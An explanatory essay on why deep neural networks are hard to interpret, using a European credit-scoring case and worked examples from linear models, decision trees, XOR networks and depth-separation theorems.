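# The Black Box Problem in Deep Learning: Why More Accurate Predictions Can Be Harder for Individual Users to Understand

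## How a neural network reaches a prediction, and what "black box" means

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning that uses programs called neural networks. Training adjusts a network to fit a large set of examples, and the network then makes predictions about new cases, such as whether a scan shows a tumor, which word comes next, or who will repay a loan. The black box problem is that people can observe a network's inputs and outputs, and measure how often the outputs are right, without understanding how the inputs led to the outputs. This matters most to people who receive a single output and want to know the reason for it.

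In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the court papers, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. She wanted to know why, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The firm had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also shown her a very good score, which made the refusal harder to understand. It claimed trade secrecy over the rest. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the firm to hand over her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her on each factor, and the intervals within which that value stays the same.

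The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation, but that neither "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" nor a description of every step in the process would be concise and intelligible enough to count as one. In *Explaining Credit Scores*, Langenbucher and Bauer doubt that this helps consumers, since an expert acting for CK could have made good use of the formula even if CK could not.

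Dun & Bradstreet's system may have been quite simple, since one value per factor, constant over an interval, sounds more like a points table than a neural network. The gap between having a formula and having an explanation is far wider for deep networks. A network consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the file that stores them can print every one and redo the calculation for a single applicant. Secrecy keeps many outsiders from the file, but those who have it, including lenders, can still be unable to explain the prediction. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) that some creditors use models that make it difficult, perhaps impossible, to identify the specific reasons for a refusal, and that a creditor's failure to understand its own methods is no defense.

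### The older meaning of "black box"

In science and engineering, a black box is a system that an observer studies only through its inputs and outputs. The term became popular through wartime radar research at MIT, where amplifiers and filters sat in black-speckled enclosures. W. Ross Ashby, an early theorist of control systems, imagined a sealed device of alien origin. An experimenter flips its switches, notes that a dial moves or the casing warms up, and after enough trials can predict what the device will do without knowing how it works. Many different mechanisms could produce the same record, so the experimenter cannot tell from the record which one is inside. Sometimes observers choose not to look inside, as when a software tester checks a program's outputs without reading the source code.

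A neural network fits this older usage badly. The mathematician Norbert Wiener contrasted black boxes with "white boxes", which engineers build to a known structural plan, and a network's designers do know its plan. In machine learning, the term has broadened to cover a system whose inputs and outputs a person can observe without understanding how it gets from one to the other. By this definition, a scoring formula can be a black box to CK even if an actuary understands it fully.

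### Learning from examples

Most of these models come from supervised learning, which starts with cases whose outcome people already know. For a lender, each past loan is a training example with input variables, such as income and existing debts, and an outcome, say 1 for default and 0 for repayment. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers (its parameters) that turns the input variables into a prediction.

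A loss function measures how bad the predictions are. A common choice is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, averaged over the examples. If a borrower defaulted and the model had predicted a risk of 0.2, the loss on that case is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. If the model had predicted 0.9, the loss would be 0.01. Training means searching for parameters that make the loss small. In the lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists*, Hanada (2026) sees no conceptual difference between this and fitting a line or curve to points on a graph.

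A model with enough parameters could memorize its training examples, so a low loss on them is little evidence that it will predict new cases well. Developers therefore hold back some data and test the model on it. Predictive accuracy here means performance on this held-out data. Hanada warns against the common mistake of trying several models, keeping the one with the best test result, and then quoting that result as if the test data had played no part in the choice. Because this fits the choice of model to the test set, careful developers compare models on a third set, the validation data.

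The simplest measure of accuracy is the share of held-out cases that the model gets right. It depends on a cut-off, since someone must decide how high a predicted risk counts as a "no". Another measure, the AUC (short for "area under the curve"), does not need one. Applied to loans, the definition in Google's *Classification*, a lesson for developers, makes the AUC the probability that the model ranks a random borrower who defaulted as a higher risk than a random borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. But the cut-off matters a great deal to the person who is refused. Langenbucher and Bauer suspect that CK's operator had a fixed minimum score, which CK could not have learned from the AUC.

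Good results on held-out data also don't show what a model relies on. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, mentions a whale detector that relied on artifacts in the audio files instead of whale sounds. This did not lower its test performance, presumably because the test recordings had the same artifacts.

### Models that a person can read

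Some models let people read the prediction rule directly. The simplest is the linear model, which multiplies each input variable by a weight and adds up the results. In *Example*, Molnar fits one to daily bicycle rentals. The sum starts at about 2,399 bikes. Each extra degree of temperature adds 110.7, a holiday subtracts 686.1, and rain, snow or a storm subtracts 1,901.5 compared with good weather. From these weights, a reader can calculate that a rainy day would have to be about 17 degrees warmer than a day with good weather for the model to predict as many rentals. For yes-or-no outcomes, logistic regression passes the same kind of sum through an S-shaped curve to turn it into a probability.

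A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether an applicant missed a payment last year and, if so, whether their debts exceed half their yearly income. Each answer leads to another question or to a prediction, and the applicant can trace the path from the top to the outcome. The path is an if-then rule, and the same debt can lead to different predictions depending on an earlier answer.

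An additive model replaces the fixed weights of a linear model with curves, one for each input variable. For example, risk might fall steeply with age up to 30 and then level off, which no single weight could express. To read a prediction, a person finds the height of each curve at their own value and adds the heights together. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes a popular version, the explainable boosting machine, whose users inspect one plot per input variable. Some additive models also include terms for pairs of variables to capture interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) likens additive models to the scorecards widely used in credit risk. If Dun & Bradstreet's formula was additive, CK could in principle have seen which factor she lost her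 points on.

None of these forms guarantees that anyone will understand the model. *Towards Explainability of Machine Learning Models in Insurance Pricing* (2020) points out that people who call linear models and trees interpretable assume, without saying so, that the models have only a few input variables. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) says that deep trees and linear models with hundreds of variables and complex interaction terms are not easy to understand.

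### From one neuron to a deep network

A neuron in a neural network is a small linear model whose output passes through a simple function. The linear model multiplies each input by a weight, then adds the results and a constant called the bias. The usual function today is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 2 on debts, a weight of −1 on income and a bias of −3. With debts of 5 and an income of 4, the sum is 10 − 4 − 3 = 3, so the neuron outputs 3. With debts of 2 and the same income, the sum is −3 and the neuron outputs 0.

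A layer is a group of neurons that all take the same inputs. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and a network with several layers between input and output, called hidden layers, is deep. (Hanada sets the minimum at two hidden layers but concedes that other people require more.) Without the nonlinear function at the end of each neuron, every layer would only compute weighted sums of weighted sums. These are still weighted sums, so the whole network would be equivalent to one linear model.

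Two layers can already do something that a linear model cannot. Take the rule "one or the other but not both", which Hanada illustrates with football fans in Liverpool, who support Liverpool or Everton but never the two together, Paul McCartney excepted. Call the inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and let each neuron output 1 if its sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Three neurons are enough:

| Neuron | Its sum | When it outputs 1 |
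|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 − x₁ − x₂ | unless both inputs are 1 |
| B | −0.5 + x₁ + x₂ | if at least one input is 1 |
| Output | −1.5 + A + B | if A and B are both 1 |

This network has only nine numbers, so a person can work out what each neuron does in a few minutes. That is much harder in a large network. A color picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 input numbers, so a single layer of 1,000 neurons that each take the whole picture as input needs 30 million weights. Each weight is as easy to look up as the −0.5 in the table, but a weight in a later layer multiplies the output of neurons that combine the outputs of earlier neurons, so its meaning depends on everything before it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives this recursion as the reason deep models tend to be black boxes.

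Nobody picks those 30 million weights by hand. Training starts from more or less random values and corrects them a little at a time. At each step the computer works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and then shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. Hanada compares the procedure, gradient descent, to finding the bottom of a valley in the dark by letting a ball roll a short way, stopping it, and letting it roll again. Gradient descent would not work with the on-off neurons in the table, because a slight change in a weight usually leaves their output unchanged, so the ball has no slope to roll down. ReLU has a slope wherever the sum is positive. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook,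 defines deep learning by this combination of deep networks and gradient-based training.

Gradient descent can also train a linear model, so the training method doesn't explain why some models are readable and others aren't. With squared loss, a linear model normally has a single lowest point, while the loss of a deep network can have many dips, and gradient descent is guaranteed only to find one of them. That dip may correspond to a bad rule. In Hanada's example, several training pictures of Siberian Huskies have snow in the background, and the network may learn that "snow means dog". Computing each correction from a small random batch of examples helps, because that dip disappears whenever the batch contains no huskies in the snow, but it doesn't show which rule the finished network follows.

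### Transformers

The language models behind chatbots are deep networks of a type called the transformer. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. In each layer, a step called attention first moves information between tokens. For each token, it assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and brings in a weighted mixture of their contents. In "the bank raised its rates", attention might give "bank" a large weight when processing "its". A small network of ordinary neurons then processes each token separately.

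Both steps add their results to the list of numbers at a position rather than overwriting it, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can examine how much a given layer contributed to the total. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training on plain text doesn't require people to label examples, since the right answer is the token that actually comes next. The loss is high when the model gave that token a low probability.

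### The claim about accuracy

Many people believe that the models that predict best are also the hardest to understand. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) disputes a strong version of this belief, that complex models always outperform more interpretable ones. Whether a complex model predicts better needs to be tested on held-out data, and the answer may differ between photographs and tables of loan applications.

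## Kinds of opacity and kinds of interpretability

In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or governments, a lack of technical training, and a mismatch between computations over a great many variables and the way people reason. CK faced the first two, because the method was secret and she would have needed help to read the formula. A deep network would have added the third, which even an expert with the complete file might not overcome.

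Firms have motives for secrecy besides keeping a formula from competitors. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes how borrowers can raise their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. This improves their debt ratio but not their ability to repay, so the score may predict less well if many people do it. (FICO, the American credit-scoring company, nevertheless suggests ways to improve one's rating.)

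Disclosure removes the opacity that comes from secrecy. Training or an expert acting on their behalf can help people who cannot read a formula. Both problems can arise even with a ten-line points table. Only the mismatch between how a model computes and how people reason is special to complex models, and it affects the people who build them as well as those who receive their predictions.

### Opaque to whom, and when

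People use "opaque" to describe both AI systems and the situation of a person who faces one, as Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) offers a definition that connects the two uses. Under this definition, a process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if, at t, X does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque to X if X could never know them all, given the kind of being X is. Humphreys held that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because no one can examine and justify every step between the underlying model and the output.

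Because the definition mentions a time as well as a person, opacity can end. Some equations can only be solved by brute calculation today, and Humphreys accepts that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions. Similarly, researchers' failure to understand a neural network so far doesn't prove that it is "essentially" opaque, meaning that no human could ever understand it.

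Whether a neural network is opaque depends on which of its elements count as relevant. Humphreys says that this varies with the kind of process, and that one person may need a step in a mathematical proof that another finds too trivial to mention. If the relevant elements are the weights and the arithmetic, the network is hardly opaque to anyone with the file, but if they include what the weights do in combination, the same person may know very little.

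Which elements are relevant depends on what the person is trying to do. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it interferes with particular purposes, such as making sure that a model works beyond the cases it was built on, or helping clinicians make good decisions with it. The definition of opacity should therefore include a purpose as well as a person and a time. A system is opaque to a person at a given time if they don't know what they would need to know, for their purpose, to understand why it gave its output.

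### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program, and a person can have one but lack another. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of how the program ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data.

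Creel argues that a person can have any of these without the others. Climate modelers combine separate models of oceans, ice and clouds, and patch the connections with fixes that have no scientific rationale. After enough patches, it may be hard to state the rules that the whole program follows. In cosmology, scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same mathematical model through two standard software packages and found coding errors by comparing the results. They knew what the code was supposed to compute, but not how it actually did so. Sound code can also give a bad result on a particular run, for example when cosmic rays corrupt data from a balloon-borne telescope.

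Creel illustrates run opacity in the courts with a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Such scores often use prior arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same crimes, the data will be biased, and nobody can find that bias by studying the algorithm or the code. Similarly, if Dun & Bradstreet had stored a stranger's debts in CK's file, understanding the formula perfectly would not have revealed the mistake.

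In machine learning, "the algorithm" can mean the learning algorithm, gradient descent, which researchers know because they chose it, or the procedure that the trained network follows, which they usually don't know. Creel points out that a person with the weights of a fairly small network could trace every neuron's response to a new picture and predict how the network will classify it. That person still wouldn't know why the network classifies pictures successfully, or how much each neuron contributed. In Creel's terms, the person has some structural transparency but lacks functional transparency.

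Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider keep about 100 of the 600 million collisions their detector registers each second, and have considered using deep learning to choose them. Some objected because they could not have reconstructed why the network kept one collision and discarded another.

Creel also uses the point against Humphreys, who had suggested in earlier work that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down enough for a person to examine each step. She replies that speed was never the problem, since computers do even trivial sums too fast to follow, yet people can check them afterward. Size is a problem, because checking every line of a long program could take more than a lifetime. Even someone who had checked every line might not see how the steps work together to produce the result.

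### Transparency and explanation after the fact

Interpretability is the degree to which a given person can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs. Like opacity, it comes in several kinds. Lipton noticed that papers often called models interpretable without defining the term. He divided the idea into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc interpretability, which concerns what people can learn from the model besides its prediction.

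A person may want transparency about the whole model, its parts or its training:

- A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input data and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks that the limits of human cognition leave only several orders of magnitude to argue about.
- A model is *decomposable* if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. This rules out models whose input variables are anonymous or heavily processed.
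- A model has *algorithmic transparency* if people understand the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a single solution. They have no such guarantee for modern deep networks.

Even a decomposable model can be misleading. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. The people most at risk are presumably also more likely to get vaccinated, so a model without those variables can make the vaccine look harmful.

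The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats these properties as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent, but Lipton's definitions don't guarantee that. For the forum post *Interpretability in ML*, the author trained a decision tree with three levels of questions on images of digits, using the brightness of 784 pixels as input variables. The tree is easy to simulate because anyone can answer three questions about brightness in a few seconds. But its parts make little sense, and the author could not tell why training had settled on those pixels.

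Post-hoc explanations explain a model's output after the model has produced it, and can come from a separate method or the model itself. A diagnostic system might explain its diagnosis of a tumor by showing similar tumors from its records. This explanation is local because it covers one prediction, while a global explanation covers the model's behavior over all cases. Post-hoc methods are attractive because developers can keep an accurate black box and add explanations later.

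An explanation produced after the fact may have low faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the model computed. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses actions in a game and another describes the strategy in words. Its designers trained the second model to reproduce explanations that human players had given, so its account could be plausible but wrong about the first model. He adds that people are interpretable only through after-the-fact explanations, which are not always honest. Colleges have said they based admissions decisions on virtues like "leadership" when the real reason was often racial or gender discrimination.

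### Two ways to grasp a model

Most philosophers have approached interpretability through black boxes. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, starts from models that people already find readable and asks what makes them so. He considers only whether a person understands the model's rule, leaving aside whether the rule is true of the world. Even on this narrow question, he finds that people understand linear models and decision trees in different ways. A linear model has the form

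f(x) = β + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where β is a constant and each input variable x has its own weight w. The same change in an input has the same effect everywhere. In Molnar's bicycle model, an extra degree adds as many rentals on a cold day as on a hot one, so a person who has seen what a degree does once knows what it always does. A tree has the form

f(x) = c₁·I(x in R₁) + c₂·I(x in R₂) + … + cₘ·I(x in Rₘ)

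Each R is a group of cases with the same answers to the tree's questions, and each c is the prediction for that group. I equals 1 if the case belongs to the group and 0 if it doesn't, so only one term contributes to any applicant's prediction. A person can't infer a tree's prediction for people without missed payments from its prediction for people with them. To understand a tree, a person has to see how it divides all possible cases into groups and what it predicts for each group.

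Räz looked for a mathematical property that explains why linear models and decision trees are both readable, but did not find one. Smoothness, for example, can't explain it, because a linear model's predictions change smoothly while a tree's predictions jump. The only functions in both families are constants, which give every case the same prediction. Constants are maximally interpretable, but a lender can't use them to tell applicants apart.

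According to Räz, a model tends to be less interpretable when it has more input variables, is larger, uses more complicated curves, or includes more complex interactions. These four factors can't be combined into a single score, since a small tree may contain interactions among several variables and still be easy to read. Deep networks are hard to interpret in all four respects.

### Krishnan's objection

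The philosopher Maya Krishnan (2020) doubts that interpretability is a clear enough concept to be worth pursuing. Defining an interpretable model as an understandable one leaves open what people should understand about it. Pedeferri (2021), in *Against Interpretability*, a summary of Krishnan's paper, lists the prediction itself, the inner workings that produced it, and the justification for it as possibilities. Describing how a signal passed through a network can explain what caused a refusal without showing that the refusal was justified. Krishnan compares such an explanation to describing one's neurons firing when asked for reasons. She also thinks that people want interpretability for the sake of other goals, such as fairness, and should pursue those goals by whatever means work. But she doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

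The survey *Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2023) cites a dozen works that try to define interpretability, many of them in similar but subtly different ways. Even when papers share a term, they may use it differently. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* uses Lipton's three notions of transparency, but applies "algorithmic transparency" to the path from input to output, whereas Lipton meant the training procedure.

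Räz replies that a concept can take several forms without being vague. Mathematicians prove theorems by very different methods, yet they can say clearly whether a given proof works. Likewise, we can say exactly what a person grasps about a decision tree and about a linear model. In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) proposes classifying interpretability by which part of machine learning someone wants to explain and which part they use to explain it. This is a good account of what people should understand, but it is less reassuring about deep networks.

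The four kinds of model that Räz examines are all fairly readable, and he concedes that their tools won't carry over to deep networks in a straightforward way. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, as the search for causal explanations that can be proved false, and argue that faithfulness is well defined for such explanations. This makes the goal more precise, but a causal explanation still isn't a justification, so that part of Krishnan's objection stands.

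But people often need to know the cause of a decision before they can argue about its justification. If CK was refused because of a stranger's debts, she would have to find that out before she could say why the refusal was wrong. People also can't always pursue the further goals directly. Lipton thinks the demand for interpretability arises when people care about things they struggle to measure. An employer may want a hiring algorithm to be ethical as well as productive, but can't easily turn ethics into a number for training to optimize.

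Krishnan's objection is strongest against unqualified claims that a model is interpretable. Lipton also rejects such claims, and asks anyone who makes one to define the term first. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* defines an interpretable system as one that the relevant stakeholders can understand. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which argues for using interpretable models, also qualifies the concept by treating interpretability as specific to a domain.

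### Four test cases

Suppose a lender scores applicants by adding up points for ten facts about each one, and keeps the points table secret. A clerk can work out a total in a minute, and every entry has a plain meaning. FICO chose logistic regression for its credit models partly for this kind of readability. The scorecard is a black box to applicants but not to the clerk. Secrecy is the only source of opacity, so publishing the table would remove it for anyone who can add.

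A neural network with public weights is the opposite case, since nobody is hiding anything. But *Seeing without knowing* warns against equating the ability to see a system with knowledge of how it works. A person doing one multiplication per second without sleeping would need about 347 days to work through just the layer of 30 million weights in the earlier color picture example, and would end up with the right numbers but no rule explaining them. Most people also lack the training to read the file of weights, but experts struggle to understand the network too, so the main source of opacity is the mismatch between its calculations and human reasoning. Whether the network is essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense is an open question, since researchers may yet find ways to recover the procedure it learned.

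A decision tree with 10,000 leaves, the end points that hold its predictions, is opaque to some people and not to others. If the tree is evenly balanced, an applicant has to answer at most 14 yes-or-no questions, because 14 questions in a row can lead to as many as 16,384 leaves. She can check her own path in a minute or two. An auditor who wants to understand the whole tree has to understand 9,999 questions. Reading every path at 30 seconds each would take more than 80 hours, and the auditor would be unlikely to remember them all. Lipton observed that a tree's size can grow much faster than the time it takes to make one prediction. Creel argues that being able to follow one path does not make the whole model transparent, since transparency would then be a matter of luck. The auditor's problem is again the mismatch, even though each question is easy to understand.

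A linear model with 10,000 input variables is easier for the auditor to understand than for the applicant. The auditor knows the form of the whole rule and can look up how a change in any one variable affects the score, and that effect is the same for everyone. The applicant's score is a sum of 10,000 terms, which would take her almost 28 hours to work out at 10 seconds per term. If the terms are of similar size, no short list of them explains why she was refused. The mismatch causes the opacity here too, but it makes the single prediction harder to understand than the general rule.

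Erasmus and Brunet (2022) might say that the long sum still explains the refusal. In *Interpretability and Unification*, they defend the view that adding complexity to an explanation does not make what it explains any less explainable, against an objection by the philosopher Prasetya. Even if they are right, an explanation can be useless to the person who receives it, and the Court of Justice required one that was concise and intelligible.

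Trees and linear models are the standard examples of interpretable models, yet the network with nine numbers in the earlier table is easier to understand as a whole than either. Lipton likewise says that deep trees and very large linear models could be less transparent than compact neural networks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* accordingly limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

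## How added complexity raises accuracy and removes the simple rule

Limiting the depth of a decision tree keeps it readable but restricts the patterns it can fit. Suppose repayment depends on the answers to five questions together, but each path through the tree can include only three. Even the best tree of this depth will misclassify some applicants. More training examples help a lender find that tree but don't make it more accurate. The gap between the best model of the permitted kind and the best possible prediction is called the approximation error.

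*Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) separates approximation error from two other sources of error. Estimation error comes from learning from limited examples, and optimization error comes from failing to find the best fit to those examples. More data reduces estimation error and better training reduces optimization error, but only a richer class of models reduces approximation error. Some error remains even after all three are reduced, because two borrowers with identical records may behave differently.

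### A pattern that no additive model can fit

Two yes/no variables are enough to produce approximation error. Suppose two medicines for the same complaint each work alone but cancel each other out. Let x₁ be 1 for patients who take medicine A and x₂ be 1 for patients who take medicine B, with the four combinations equally common. The target is 1 if the patient recovers, which happens when exactly one variable is 1. Programmers call this rule XOR, for "exclusive or", and Hanada illustrated it with football fans in Liverpool.

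A linear model predicts β + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its predictions for a patient who takes neither medicine and a patient who takes both add up to 2β + w₁ + w₂, and so do its predictions for a patient who takes only A and a patient who takes only B. Additive models have the same restriction, because a curve over a variable with two values is just two numbers. But the right answers add up to 0 for the first pair of patients and 2 for the second. The sizes of the four errors must therefore add up to at least 2, or 0.5 on average. The mean squared error is lowest, at 0.25, when all four errors are 0.5 in size, which happens only if the model predicts 0.5 for everyone. More data would not reduce this minimum.

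A network with two ReLU neurons gets every case right:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| Patient takes | Right answer | Best additive model | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only B | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* works through this network and explains why the linear model fails. When x₁ is 0, the prediction should rise with x₂, and when x₁ is 1, it should fall. A linear model has one fixed weight on x₂ and cannot use x₁ to change it.

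The network's error is 0, but it no longer follows the simple rule. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 now adds 1 to the prediction for a patient who doesn't take B and subtracts 1 for a patient who does, so there is no longer a single answer to whether medicine A helps. The average effect of zero is correct but doesn't describe any patient, which is also a problem for methods that explain predictions one variable at a time.

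*Deep Feedforward Networks* adds that gradient descent would usually not find such clean whole-number weights. A trained network might give the same four answers using untidy decimal weights, and a reader would have to work out that those weights represent the rule "one or the other but not both".

### Counting interactions

The rule for the two medicines is still readable in another form:

x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

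A patient gets one point for each medicine taken and loses two for taking both, so the score is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, where each variable is 1 if the patient takes that medicine and 0 if not. The product x₁x₂ is an interaction, and an additive model can include it if the model allows terms for pairs of variables.

Even one interaction takes care to interpret, because people can write the same function in ways that seem to contradict each other, as Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*. In the formula above, x₁ has a weight of +1. If x₂ is instead 1 for patients who do *not* take B, the formula becomes 1 − x₁ − x₂ + 2x₁x₂, and the weight on x₁ is −1. With the original coding, the formula can also be written as 0.5 − 2(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5), where x₁ has no effect of its own. All three formulas give every patient the same prediction.

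Lengerich and colleagues propose counting variation as an interaction only if fewer variables cannot explain it. For the two medicines, this definition selects the formula in which x₁ has no effect of its own. The choice depends on how common each combination is among the patients, so a reader needs that information as well as the formula.

By this definition, XOR is a pure interaction, which makes it the worst case for an additive model. By contrast, if patients recovered only when they took both medicines, the best additive model would predict −0.25 for those who take neither, 0.25 for those who take one and 0.75 for those who take both. Its mean squared error would be 0.0625, a third of the error from the best constant prediction. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would classify every patient correctly. So a model can leave out an interaction without losing accuracy if only the yes-or-no answer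 matters.

The main difficulty is the number of possible interactions. Twenty yes/no variables form 190 pairs, and a patient reader could study a small table for each pair in an afternoon. But the variables also form 1,140 groups of three, and 1,048,575 non-empty combinations in all, each of which can have its own term. Whether x₁ helps may then depend on the other 19 variables, which have 524,288 possible combinations of values. The 30,000 input numbers of the earlier color picture form almost 450 million pairs.

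Searching for interactions takes a lot of computation, so developers usually restrict the search. Lengerich and colleagues mention a popular restriction: considering an interaction only if its variables already have their own effects in the model. This could miss the interaction between the two medicines, since neither has any effect on average.

A neural network doesn't need a separate weight for each combination. A single neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀ − 1) has only 20 weights and a bias. Its formula has 1,048,555 terms when written as a sum of products, like the formula for the medicines, with one term for every combination of two or more variables. The neuron is still easy to understand, because its output is the number of variables equal to 1, minus one, but never below zero. A function with a million interactions can be readable if someone finds a short description of it,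 but nobody knows in advance whether one exists for a trained network.

### What depth adds

In principle, a neural network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. Cybenko and others proved this in 1989, according to the survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026). For example, a network of on-off neurons can approximate a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 with a staircase, using one neuron for each step. If the curve never rises or falls more steeply than 10 to 1, a thousand neurons are enough to keep the approximation error below 0.01 everywhere.

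These theorems guarantee that a good enough network exists, but *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the classical versions give no rate at which the error falls as the network grows. With more input variables, the staircase becomes a grid of cells. Dividing each of 20 variables into ten intervals gives 10²⁰ cells, far too many to give each its own neurons. Some functions are much easier to approximate. Mukherjee and Talukdar describe a 1993 result by Barron, who showed that for functions without too much rapid oscillation, doubling the neurons in one hidden layer halves the upper bound on the squared error.

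Adding layers can be far cheaper than adding neurons to one layer. The standard demonstration uses the tent map, a function of one variable x between 0 and 1 that needs two neurons:

m(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

The graph of m(x) is a tent that rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½, then falls in a straight line back to 0 at x = 1. A second copy of the same two neurons can take m(x) as its input. As x goes from 0 to ½, m(x) goes from 0 to 1, so the second copy's output traces a complete tent. As x goes from ½ to 1, m(x) goes from 1 back to 0, and the output traces another tent. The resulting graph has two peaks and four straight pieces. Each further copy doubles both numbers, so ten copies use 20 neurons and produce 512 peaks and 1,024 straight pieces.

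A network with one hidden layer can only add up the weighted outputs of its neurons, and each ReLU neuron bends the graph in at most one place. A graph with 1,024 straight pieces has 1,023 bends, so a single layer needs at least 1,023 neurons to produce it. A layer with 20 neurons could produce at most 21 pieces.

Anyone can calculate the output of the ten tents by hand, since each step only doubles a number or doubles its distance from 1, so the function is simulatable in Lipton's terms. But an input of 0.3 gives an output of 0.8, while an input of 0.301 gives 0.224. As x increases from 0 to 1, the output switches between rising and falling 1,023 times, so no rule of the form "more of this raises the prediction" holds over more than a small part of that range.

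Telgarsky (2016) turned this construction into a theorem in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*. For every whole number k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 neurons that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ neurons can approximate well. Averaged over all inputs, the outputs differ by at least 1/64. For k = 20, the deep network has 16,008 layers and 24,012 neurons, and a network with 20 layers would fail even with a million neurons. (For small k the theorem is less impressive. When k is 10, the deep network has 3,012 neurons and the theorem only rules out shallower ones with up to 1,024.)

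The proof relies on counting how often each function crosses the value ½. Adding neurons to a layer adds crossings, while adding layers multiplies them, and a function with few crossings can't closely match one with many. The theorem also covers boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many trees and so, like a wide layer, gain crossings only by addition.

Telgarsky's function has a single input variable, so its difficulty does not come from interactions between inputs. It is also an unusual function that no lender or doctor would need. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the theorem's value conceptual, because it shows that composition can create structure that is unnatural for shallow networks.

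### How much of this trained networks use

With many input variables, the straight pieces become regions, and within each region a ReLU network is an ordinary linear model with its own weights. A person who worked out the weights for one applicant's region could say exactly how a little more income would change the score, but the effect may be different in another region. In 2014, Montúfar and colleagues derived a lower bound on the maximum number of regions a network can have. According to *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), they concluded that deep networks can have exponentially more regions than shallow ones with the same number of parameters.

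That is a maximum, and trained networks seem to stay far below it. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, trained networks to recognize handwritten digits and counted the regions along straight lines through the space of possible images. The count was close to the number of neurons before training and stayed within a small constant factor of that number during training. All the networks classified 95% to 98% of the test images correctly. These counts don't give the total number of regions, but exponential growth should have been visible in them, since Telgarsky's pieces all lie along one line.

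Hanin and Rolnick also added a little random noise to the weights and biases of a network that computed Telgarsky's sawtooth, and most of the teeth disappeared. Such extreme functions need precisely chosen weights, which training is unlikely to find. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) reports similarly few regions even in networks trained to memorize their examples, although more regions would have helped with that task.

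The remaining regions still matter to someone who wants a rule. Hanin and Rolnick found that the distance from a typical input to the nearest border between regions was roughly one divided by the number of neurons, so in a larger network, a smaller change in the input is enough to change the weights that apply.

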